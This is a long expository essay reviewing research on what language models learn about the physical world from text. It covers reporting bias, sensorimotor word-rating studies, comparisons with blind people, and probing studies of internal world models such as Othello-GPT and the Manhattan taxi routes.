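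*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) studies an approximation to epiplexity that is quick to compute and can be used as a training target. It proves that two sets of learned features can have the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. In the paper's image experiments, the features that were easier to predict were also worse for most classification tests. The proof concerns the approximation rather than epiplexity itself, but it gives an extreme example of how a measure of structure can fail to reflect usefulness.

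LeCun also rejects models that predict pixels, which gives him a more specific reply. Prediction error gives every bit the same weight. It takes about one bit to record whether a cup at the edge of a table will fall, while the grain of the wood and the flicker of the light may take thousands. A network trained to reduce its total error may therefore use most of its capacity on the grain. LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), predicts an abstract summary of what is missing instead of the pixels. The finding that over 99% of the information in the pictures is random fits his objection rather well. It is a reason to avoid predicting every pixel, but it doesn't show how much a model could learn from the same pictures by predicting something else.

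### Learning from what people have already worked out

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, suggests in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that language models may acquire some of the mind's abilities by copying what human minds do, through "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If so, their success with a simple learning method doesn't show that the mind learns in a similar way. Copying could also explain why text works so well. A language model can copy parts of the representations of the physical world that people already have, whereas a model trained on video has to learn its own.

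A repair manual that tells the reader to check the fuse first sums up many mechanics' experience of what usually goes wrong. A video of the same repairs would show hands, tools, glare and a cluttered bench, and the learner would have to work out that the fuse mattered. In Finzi and colleagues' terms, the mechanics have already done computation that a learner with limited computing power might be unable to do. This would make text easier to learn from than raw observation.

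It also makes text second-hand. A model can learn the mechanics' conclusion without learning how they reached it, and it may struggle when a new machine fails in a way nobody has described. Levine's title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* compares GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave, who hears the prisoners talking but never sees even the shadows. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University use the same allegory to describe text as a lossy compression of reality.

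Levine's explanation is a hypothesis, and not the only one that fits. Yang and colleagues observed in 2024 that text and video were both abundant online, but that developers had made much less use of video outside entertainment. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where researchers put their effort. Learning from second-hand material also does not necessarily limit a model to what its sources knew. In some of the artificial tasks that Finzi and colleagues studied, networks learned structure that the process generating the data did not contain.

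If Levine is right, the epiplexity rankings are weaker evidence against sensory data than they first seem. The people who wrote the text learned much of what they knew by seeing and handling things, and their brains have limited computing power too. Evolution gave them a head start, but they still had to learn from experience such facts as which fuses blow. Sensory data must therefore contain a great deal that a suitable learner can extract, even if a transformer predicting pixels extracts little of it.

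## What human writing leaves out

Text can contain a lot of learnable structure and still lack much of what a learner needs to know about cups, bananas or pain. People write for readers who can see and touch things, so they leave out much of what those readers can fill in themselves.

### Why writers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A writer who follows this rule mentions a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between what people write about and what is common in the world.

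Paik and colleagues asked people to rate how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with counts of words. Writers put a colour word in front of about 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars, but under 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that most often precedes an object's name gave the right answer for only 44% of these single-coloured objects. Language models of the time, including GPT-2, scored between 34% and 43%.

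Much larger models largely overcame this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) showed models five worked examples and then asked for the colour of most objects of a given kind, such as bananas or carrots. GPT-3 gave the right colour for 82% of the single-coloured objects and Google's PaLM for 81%. Across all the objects, larger versions of PaLM matched people's answers more closely and the word counts slightly less. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may draw on longer passages, or may have learned that words such as "most" signal what is typical. One recipe instruction to wait until green bananas turn yellow can outweigh many mentions of green bananas. Reporting bias makes a fact rare in text, which misleads a learner that only counts neighbouring words, but the text may still contain the fact.

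Writers also tend to omit numbers, positions and the order of events. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied image captions, where someone at a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the crowd. They estimate that only 1.7% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, give a count of something visible. About 0.2% describe what comes before or after, 0.1% say where one thing is relative to another, and 0.1% say what is absent. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2%.

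Grice's rule explains these omissions too. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there were six or seven. "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the arrangement matters, and it leaves unclear whose left the writer means. A caption for a photograph of a boy throwing a ball doesn't need to say that the ball will come down.

Scale helped less with position, time order and counting than with colour. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. More data and larger networks did not make it better at recognising positions or before and after, and they improved its counting only slowly. One reason may be that black looks much the same on a shoe and a horse, so a model can learn the colour once and reuse it, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Leading commercial models of 2024 did far better, but outsiders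 cannot tell why because the developers do not publish the training data.

English has words for all of this. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to mention time and absence, the share of captions mentioning time rose from 2% to 44%, and the share mentioning absence rose from 2% to 52%. Captions are also an extreme case because the reader can see the picture, whereas someone writing an accident report has to state where the cars were.

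### Sequence and sensation

Other losses come from the form of language. Words come one at a time, so a writer has to put simultaneous events in some order. When a cup falls from a high chair, the child laughs, the milk spreads and a parent lunges, all within a second. The word "while" shows that these events overlapped, but not that the laugh began just before the crash. A writer could describe the timing exactly, but the description would take far longer to read than the event took to happen. Xie and Alanwar report that speech conveys information at about the same slow rate in 17 languages, because languages spoken faster convey less per syllable. Listeners also have to process speech in chunks before it fades from memory.

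Longer works also leave things out. A research paper presents a branching search as a single story and usually omits failed experiments. Xie and Alanwar cite tests in which researchers replaced papers with packages that kept the record of the search and the raw evidence, and success at reproducing the results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. So some of what the papers left out was useful, and it was information that people can write down.

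Sensations are harder to convey in writing. A reader gets only a description of a smell, and it may be vague. Xie and Alanwar describe a survey of 20 languages, in most of which smell was the hardest sense to put into words. English speakers usually name the source, as in "it smells of lemon". The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name smells as consistently as colours. So how much a description loses depends partly on the language.

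Putting an experience into words can interfere with memory of it. In a replication by 22 laboratories, volunteers watched a video and described a face from it 20 minutes later. They were then 16 percentage points less likely to identify the face correctly than people who had not described it.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in terms of probability. When the world is in state s, a writer produces text x with probability P(x | s), and a learner must infer P(s | x). But many states can produce the same sentence, so the text may not determine the state. "She caught the ball" fits countless movements of the arm and fingers. Alaswad and colleagues argue that more text may not remove this ambiguity unless the learner also has a built-in preference for some kinds of explanation over others. This seems right for details that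 almost nobody records, such as how hard each finger pressed, but it is less convincing for facts that many texts touch on indirectly, as the colour results show.

### How models rate the meanings of words

The most thorough test of what models still learn despite these losses is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). It compares models with people on about 4,442 English words, using two existing sets of human ratings.

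For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on general qualities. Xu and colleagues used seven of these ratings, which cover how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing a word refers to is. They call these qualities non-sensorimotor, although excitement clearly involves the body. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and by acting with each of five parts of the body. The six senses are the usual five and interoception, the perception of one's own internal state, such as hunger.

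The models that Xu and colleagues tested are now old. They collected the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May and June 2023, and they also tested Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times. The researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience things because the models kept responding that they had no body when asked how strongly they themselves did.

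The first analysis measured, for each scale, how closely a model's ranking of the words matched people's. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports median correlations on the non-sensorimotor scales of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, the medians were 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlation was above 0.9 for pleasantness but only 0.58 for actions with the feet and legs.

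Because people disagree with one another, the 2025 study also tested whether a model resembled an individual person as closely as another person did. GPT-4 did so on all seven non-sensorimotor scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor scales. The other three models did so on some non-sensorimotor scales, but on none of the sensory or motor scales.

A further analysis looked at how the scales combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses once taste and appearance count as well. Xu and colleagues therefore treated a word's ratings within a domain as the coordinates of a point, and measured the distance between every pair of words x and y:

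d(x, y) = √Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Here xₖ is the rating of word x on scale k. They then correlated the model's distances with those of each human rater. This method, representational similarity analysis, shows whether the model arranges the words as a person does. The table gives the average results.

| | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
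| PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, averaged | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The OpenAI models' large drop was in the motor domain. GPT-4 arranged words by their sensory qualities about as well as by their general ones, which the paper's title does not suggest. The Google models fell sharply in both domains. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor result may arise because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body, but the ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales related to vision, which Xu and colleagues link to its training on images. But DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-trained model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be the only way to improve. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025)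 found that models agreed less with people on the Lancaster norms than on the Glasgow norms, and that models with visual training did no better on the visual scale.

A model could match these ratings perfectly without sensory knowledge. A person who rates "rose" highly for smell records that roses smell strongly, not what the smell is like. Plenty of writing mentions the scent of roses, so it is surprising when a model does badly at matching the ratings. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may only use it poorly when it answers.

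### Training a model on people's ratings

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. In it, Wu, Conde and colleagues further trained GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that also accepts images, on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words, using a version of the same similarity analysis. Its similarity to people rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

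For the word "shouter", the original model's ratings were rather flat. After the extra training, they had clear peaks for hearing and for actions with the mouth, as people's ratings do. The training had not included the test words, so the model must already have had information connecting shouters with voices, and the training taught it to express that information as a rating.

The improvement also carried over between languages. Training on English ratings raised the model's similarity to Dutch speakers from 0.13 to 0.64. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings raised its similarity on English motor ratings from 0.11 to 0.35, even though this training included no motor ratings.

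Training on a different task helped much less. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, its motor similarity rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. They describe their method as a way to narrow an "embodiment gap", but the model received no sensory input and instead became better at predicting the numbers that people write down.

### Rating a property and thinking of it

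A rating question names the property to consider. In ordinary use, a model has to bring up the relevant properties itself, and there it differs from people much more. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers then compared the mix of categories for each word in the models' answers with the mix in people's answers.

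The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of about 0.37, while two separate groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The people had answered in German and the models in English, which may explain some of the difference. But a second experiment with other words and categories gave similar correlations, 0.36 for the best model and 0.91 for people. Larger models were no more like people than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

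Chlapanis and colleagues' results for concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, far below the human figure of more than 0.9, although they present the gap as specific to abstract concepts.

Agreement was much better when the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, taste and emotion. The table compares the two tasks. The last two models were trained on text.

| Model | Properties produced freely | All ratings | Sensory ratings | Movement ratings |
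|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling for the ratings as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. The best models have almost reached the lower figure.

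The sensory column changes how the 2025 study should be read, because newer models clearly rate sensory qualities well, some of them after pretraining only on text. The two experiments used different words and scales, though, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Movement is still a weakness. In the Llama family, the sensory correlation rose from −0.16 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 for the one with 70 billion, while the movement correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.50. This fits the idea that people write little about how they move, but a single scale of self-motion is weak evidence.

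The gap between the two tasks shows that a model can have information without including it in its answers. Asked about art, a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two small Gemma models just before the models listed properties. For most dimensions, they found some feature of the activity that tracked people's ratings, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, even though this information had little influence on the answers.

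The lack of senses does not explain this pattern very well, because models mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people did, although for different words. They mentioned emotions and internal states less often, which a supporter of embodiment could trace to the lack of a body. The difference could also come from the way developers train models to answer questions, since that training may favour definitions over personal associations. Whatever the cause, the pattern matters in practice, because a robot carrying a full cup upstairs needs to take spilling into account without being asked to rate how easily cups spill.

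### People born blind

Studies of people who have never seen test how far language can make up for a missing sense. The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar in meaning various words are, including visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". The two groups' judgments were almost identical, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. The same paper describes brain recordings in which blind people responded differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to either "freedom", which nobody can perceive, or "rain", which they can feel and hear. A rainbow is therefore more than an abstract idea to them, but it is not like something they have perceived themselves.

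Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look. Xie and Alanwar report that the groups largely agreed on shape, texture and size, and disagreed most about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups knew elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

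Colour may be the hardest to learn because little else about an object implies it. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but has to be told that it is pink. Blind people still understand a good deal about colour. In another study that Xie and Alanwar cite, blind and sighted adults gave the same kinds of reasons for why objects have the colours they do.

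Some blind people also know what colour things are but do not use that knowledge. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. The blind participants did not use colour when they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups. Similarly, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind participants shared much of sighted people's knowledge but mentioned fewer perceptual features when they described animals. They gestured as often as sighted participants did for objects that people can handle, such as bananas.

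These results partly resemble the difference between rating and producing in language models. They suggest that facts learned from other people's words are less likely to come to mind unprompted than facts learned through one's own senses. However, the blind participants' differences were mostly in what they would have learned by sight, while the models' differences largely concerned emotions and internal states.

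Blind people also keep touch, movement and hearing. A blind child can feel a dog's fur and judge its height with a hand while hearing someone say "dog". *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* examines how far touch replaces sight in such concepts. A text-trained model has no remaining sense to compensate with. The evidence therefore shows that language and the other senses together can replace much of what one sense provides, but it cannot show that language alone could replace all the senses, and no human could provide that test. However, a blind person learns about colour from far fewer words than a model reads.

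### Words as indexes

Xie and Alanwar's account would explain why some knowledge passes through language more easily than the rest. They compare a language to a codebook, a table that a sender and a receiver share. A word such as "car" is only an index into the table. The listener uses it to look up a stored entry, most of which came from the listener's senses.

People differ in what they mean by the same word. In one experiment, 100 people had among them between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", although each assumed that other people shared theirs. Conversation works because these meanings are similar enough.

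On this account, text contains the indexes and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are alike and how they combine. What the senses put into the entries is missing from text, and a model has to infer it from neighbouring words. In the older argument about grounding, Piantadosi and Hill would then be right that a model can learn the relations between concepts from text, and Harnad would also be right that perception adds something that definitions lack.

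Much of the evidence fits the idea that language models miss what people rarely put into words. Blind people's judgments about "sparkle" match sighted people's because the judgments concern relations between words. Writing conveys broad facts about animals, but people seldom describe how bears compare with cows. The weak ratings for movement also make sense if people store much of their knowledge of movement in a form they rarely describe.

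The account is less clear about where relations end and content begins. A model can learn that bananas are yellow as a link between two words, even though the fact seems sensory. The sensory ratings raise the same difficulty. If everything a model learns from text counts as a relation, no test made of words could provide evidence against the account. Testing it requires tasks in which the difference between relations and content would affect behaviour, such as choosing the ripest banana from a bunch or setting a robot hand's grip so that it doesn't bruise the fruit.

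Missing content also doesn't explain why models fail to mention things that they can rate correctly. If an entry lacked the content, models should have trouble both mentioning it and rating it.

People also use words for things they have learned little about through their own senses. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still uses the word "elm" correctly, because other people can tell the trees apart. This speaker has at least seen and touched trees, and an expert could show them the difference in an afternoon. A text-trained model depends on people's perception for every word it uses, including the words an expert would use to explain the difference.

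## What models recover from text alone

A model trained only on text never observes the things the text describes, but it may have to infer facts about them to predict the text well. Since about 2021, researchers have looked inside networks for representations of such facts, first with colour words and board games and later with city maps and photographs.

### Why prediction can require knowledge of the subject

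A language model might have to predict the next word of this story: "Ana puts two cups in an empty cupboard. Ben adds three. Ana takes one out. The number of cups in the cupboard is now". The next word is "four", although the story never mentions that number. A network could memorize the ending of every such story in its training text, but it would need a separate entry for each one and would fail on a new story. If it keeps a running count of the cups instead, the same few weights work for every story. Training reduces the average error, so it should favour counting once there are too many stories to memorize.

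Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, formalize this idea for worlds with a finite number of states, such as the positions in a game, and fixed rules for which tokens are valid in each state and which state comes next. They prove that if a model gives some probability to every valid next token, and none to any other, after every valid sequence, then it can generate every valid sequence, however long, and no invalid ones. The model must therefore in effect distinguish any two states that allow different continuations.

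Real networks only come close to this, which guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that stores nothing about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. So a low error rate alone can't show that a network represents its subject.

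### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to look inside a network is Othello-GPT, the example Andrew Ng cited. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

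Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. It receives no board, colours or rules, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memory can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

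They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activity, classified at most 80% of squares correctly, compared with 73% on an untrained network. A more complex probe, a small neural network, classified 98% correctly. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such a probe might have computed the board state on its own instead of reading it from the network's activity. However, the complex probe scored only about 75% on an untrained network, which is evidence against this.

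Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by changing that board. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. The researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified the white disc as black, then let the network finish its calculation. On the altered board, a move to the empty square traps nothing along that row. If the network relies on its internal board, it should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

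They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The average was 0.06 for another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorized the right moves for them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network stores the board in a linear form, correcting Li and colleagues' conclusion that the form was nonlinear. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Storing the board this way makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players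 once discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". A disc's colour depends on both this label and whose turn it is, in a way that a linear probe can't compute. Using the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc in the network's stored board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which worked as well as the original method.

The internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues accept that the network combines its board with various brittle shortcuts. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves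 stays low for most of the game but reaches about 7% near the end.

The training games also made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games by human players, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that this network usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board. When they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it soon made illegal moves, while the network trained on random games almost always continued legally. The random games were more varied but also far more numerous, so the comparison does not show how much the variety mattered.

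### Colour, places and dates

Othello is a small, artificial world, but researchers have found similar representations in models trained on ordinary text. Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that the language model BERT arranges colour words in a way that resembles a standard three-dimensional colour space. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes could read dates and the latitude and longitude of named places from Llama 2.

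A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but the network may not have worked it out, because the input may already contain it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measured how well a predictor could do without the network. Given only groups of two to four letters from the names of places around the world, the predictor reached an R² of 0.61, meaning that it accounted for 61% of the variation in location. An ending such as "-ville" or "-grad", for example, is a clue to where a place is. The published probes for places in the world and in the United States did better, closing 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

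For places within New York City, predictions from the letters in their names alone had an R² of 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for the smaller version of Llama 2 and 0.36 for the larger one, so the probe scores are not evidence of a city map. The Othello result holds up better against a simple baseline. A predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores changes of colour gets 81% of squares right, compared with 99% for the "mine and yours" probe.

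Li and colleagues also argue in the 2025 paper that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so a network trained on text may need to do little to produce one. Garg's check used spelling, so it doesn't settle this doubt. If simple word counts contain a map, finding one inside a network is weaker evidence about the network. But the map in the counts also shows that text contains a good deal of geographic information, which matters in the dispute over learning from text.

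A probe may also find information that has little effect on what the model produces, as Chlapanis and colleagues found with abstract nouns. Researchers can test for this by changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 example in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the writer liked the product. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing this unit at different values.

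### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether good predictions require a coherent map. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of tokens. Each sequence gave the starting point, the destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, NE". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on the shortest routes between points, a second on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets.

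All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn. The one trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of points that were not in its training data, so by the tests researchers usually applied, it had learned the city's layout.

Vafa and colleagues added two tests based on their theory. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. The distinction test uses two routes that end in different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal turns.

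| Training rides | Legal next turn | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the random-walk network failed half of the compression test. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes and found streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. For comparison, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than correct with a few errors.

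The same pattern appeared in full language models, though these are now old. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined who sat in each of three seats. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, which measures whether a model treats two sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same seating plans possible. GPT-4 often made different judgments about what else could be true when given two such sets.

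In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activity to "teleport" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection.

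They also inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a direction and recorded which intersection's representation grew most. For 77% of the streets tested, it was the intersection that the street leads to. The network was thus combining a state with an action to predict the next state, which is close to what LeCun asks of a world model. It learned to do this by predicting tokens, though in a world with eight possible moves and no uncertainty.

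The network produced bad routes when it represented its current position incorrectly. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

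This result holds only for the random-walk network. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with altered street lengths, so Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion seems right for those two. Random routes show where all sorts of turns lead, including pointless ones that efficient routes mostly leave out. Human writing probably includes both kinds of evidence. It contains many accounts of people doing sensible things, but also accident reports, failed experiments and questions about software that won't start.

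### Do language and vision models converge?

If text and images both reflect the same world, networks trained on either might come to represent it in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which likens text and images to different shadows of the same object. According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and as their data and tasks become more varied.

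A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which Li and colleagues discuss, shows that under fairly mild conditions, a long enough series of partial measurements contains the full state of the system that produced them. For example, a pendulum's shadow at any one moment doesn't reveal which way the pendulum is swinging, but a few successive positions do. However, the theorem assumes that every measurement depends on the state in the same fixed way. Text meets this condition much less well than a shadow does, because writers choose what to mention.

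Researchers test the hypothesis with pictures and their captions. A vision model processes the pictures, a language model processes the captions, and the researchers compare which items each model places close together. Suppose a vision model's three nearest neighbours for a tomato are an apple, a cherry and a red ball, while a language model's are an apple, a cherry and a cucumber. They share two of the three neighbours, so the tomato scores 2/3. If a fire engine scores 1/3, the average for the two items is 1/2. In general,

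alignment = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours considered, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' sets of neighbours for item i. The models can store information in completely different formats, because the measure uses only which items are close together.

Counting the nearest neighbours that two models share has a weakness: it ignores distance, so the models could share every neighbour and still differ on every distance. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance, so a score can be far above chance and still far from full agreement. Captions also name some of what is in the pictures, so a language model that only sorted captions by topic would still share some neighbours with a vision model.

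Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that the agreement also depends on the prompt. They gave captions of pictures and sounds to Qwen3 models, which are trained on text, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Each model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over that text. Asking a model to imagine seeing increased its agreement with a vision model and decreased its agreement with an audio model, while asking it to imagine hearing did the opposite.

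When the model was not told to "see" the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", it wrote about Thailand and nearby countries, and its nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka. When told to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and its nearest neighbours included pictures of pancakes and spaghetti. The instruction did not help when the researchers measured only how the model processed the caption, before it wrote anything.

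Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the agreement, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction also slightly improved Qwen3's accuracy when it answered questions about pictures from their captions alone, from 64.8% to 67.1%. As with the sensorimotor ratings, text-trained models seem to have more information about appearance than they normally use. It is also hard to treat a single alignment score as a fixed property of a model, since the same network can score quite differently depending on what it is writing about.

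### Learning to see from code and mathematics

Language models trained only on text can write programs that draw scenes with several objects. Han and colleagues report that vision networks trained on such pictures can work with real photographs. To find out where this visual knowledge comes from, they ran more than 100 controlled experiments using language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters.

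The researchers first trained each language model on text alone. They then connected it to a vision encoder, a network that had already learned to turn images into numbers. Using a million captioned images, they trained a small connecting network to convert these numbers into a form the language model could use. Finally, they trained the language model on 3.5 million instructions and questions, 2 million of them with images, and tested it on 16 visual tasks. Only the text varied in the main comparisons, so it accounts for the differences in scores. Because all the models had processed images before the tests, the experiments measure how well text prepares a model to use images, not what it could do without any.

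Han and colleagues trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a different kind of source, such as law, literature, food or computer code. On the visual tests that involved counting objects or judging how they were arranged in space, the best models had learned from code, mathematics and academic writing, or from writing on arts and food, which contains a lot of visual description.

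The researchers then varied how much of each kind of text a model received. More code, mathematics and scientific reasoning kept improving the visual scores until they made up about three-quarters of the text. Descriptions of visible things were also necessary, but only in small amounts. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

Code helps models with pictures more than extra descriptions of scenes do. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning learned from text also works on images. Once a vision encoder has supplied the objects, counting them or applying a rule to them may be much the same task as it is in text. The improvement appeared with three different vision encoders, which supports this explanation. They also suggest that code may help because its structure is similar to that of scenes, with parts nested within larger parts.

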